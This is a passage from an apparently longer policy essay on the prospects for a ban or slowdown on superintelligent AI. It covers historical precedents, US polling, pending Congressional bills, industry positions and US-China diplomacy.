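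The mirror bacteria case is the most recent and in some ways the closest to AI. These organisms, which do not exist yet, would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They said nobody should make them without strong evidence that they were safe. The scientists gave this warning probably at least a decade before anyone could have caused a disaster. But they gave up fairly little, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for use as drugs without making a living organism.

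Five hand-picked cases can't prove much, but the value of the technology fits the outcomes better than ease of detection or a prior disaster does. People held back from cloning although it was hard to detect and had caused no disaster, and they failed to prevent nuclear arsenals even after two cities had been destroyed. In value, AI looks much more like nuclear weapons than like cloning.

A government that expects to keep control of a superintelligence therefore faces the same choice that governments faced in 1946. A government that accepts the premises of Scenario 1 would still want the less capable AI that leads to superintelligence. A ban would therefore be easier to accept if people could keep most of the benefits of AI, as drug researchers can keep most of the benefits of their field without creating mirror bacteria. This is a practical reason to ban agents above some level of capability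 and allow tools.

The precedents are also recent. The oldest successful one has lasted less than 60 years, while *AI Survival Stories* requires a halt to last thousands of years. But several decades might be enough for someone who wants a halt only until researchers learn to build superintelligence safely.

### What voters say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, in which Hinton, Bengio and others called for a conditional prohibition. More than 100,000 people with little else in common signed it, including Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Prince Harry.

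Opinion polls give very different impressions of how popular a ban would be, depending on what they ask:

| Question put to Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
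| Safety standards, or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| A temporary ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |

The first result is from an AP-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The second is from an older survey reported in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*. The other three are from *The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026.

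Most people support a ban when a poll offers no other option. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) likewise reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. But when voters can choose safety standards instead, only about one in five prefers a ban. Most seem to want the danger removed and to believe that safety standards can remove it. Someone who accepts Scenario 1 thinks that no standard anyone can currently meet would be enough, but pollsters have not asked voters to suppose that. If they did, support for a ban might be much higher.

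Support for slowing down is easier to establish, because most people already think AI is moving too fast. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half say the same about competing with China.

### Congress and the companies

Concern among voters had produced no federal law on advanced AI by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That month, members of Congress from both parties told the Associated Press that they expected nothing to happen on AI legislation. Senator Mark Warner expressed a version of the accident theory, saying that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill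 switch bill on Wednesday*).

Prospects have since improved for regulation, though not noticeably for a ban. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, count three serious bills on advanced AI, excluding the Sanders-Casar ban. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

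The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a slowdown. It would let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, and in effect forbid fully automated AI research. It is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If the time horizons of AI agents kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold in that time. However, officials could order an emergency halt almost at once.

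Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump could veto any of these bills, and he opposes slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. He does accept some controls, however. According to Hashim and colleagues, his administration already requires something close to approval before release, and a White House body has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

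Some of the pressure to slow down comes from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies petitioned for a slower pace in July, and in September Amodei said the industry must slow down. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and that Elon Musk added his support. Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press he had never known an industry to ask for regulation like this.

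These leaders want time for regulation to catch up, which is much less than giving up superintelligence. They may also want less regulation than their speeches suggest. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Axios notes that some critics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of advertising for the industry, and would rather politicians dealt with the harm AI does on a human scale.

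Supporters of a ban don't have to oppose weaker laws. The Future of Life Institute, for example, signed the September letter to the Senate, which describes its proposals as a minimum. A regulator with the power to block models could later use that power to enforce a ban. But a weak law might satisfy voters and make a stronger one harder to pass, as Hashim worries Anthropic's draft could.

Other legislatures have been slow too. The British government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

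### China, Paris and the United Nations

Trump's argument assumes that China would not slow down too. China publicly says that countries should govern AI together. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and published an action plan for global governance. The plan discusses safety, but it also promotes the rapid spread of AI and does not propose a halt. Grace points out that if fear of China is all that stops the United States from restraining AI, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down together. An American president could also make that offer.

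International meetings have so far produced statements of principle. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can forbid anyone to build an AI system. In September an American official told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

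The two governments agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up anything it wanted, and no inspector checks compliance. They could agree because neither trusted a machine with that decision, whatever the other side did. Governments do not yet think of superintelligence this way, and until they do, they are more likely to agree to slow its development than to ban it.
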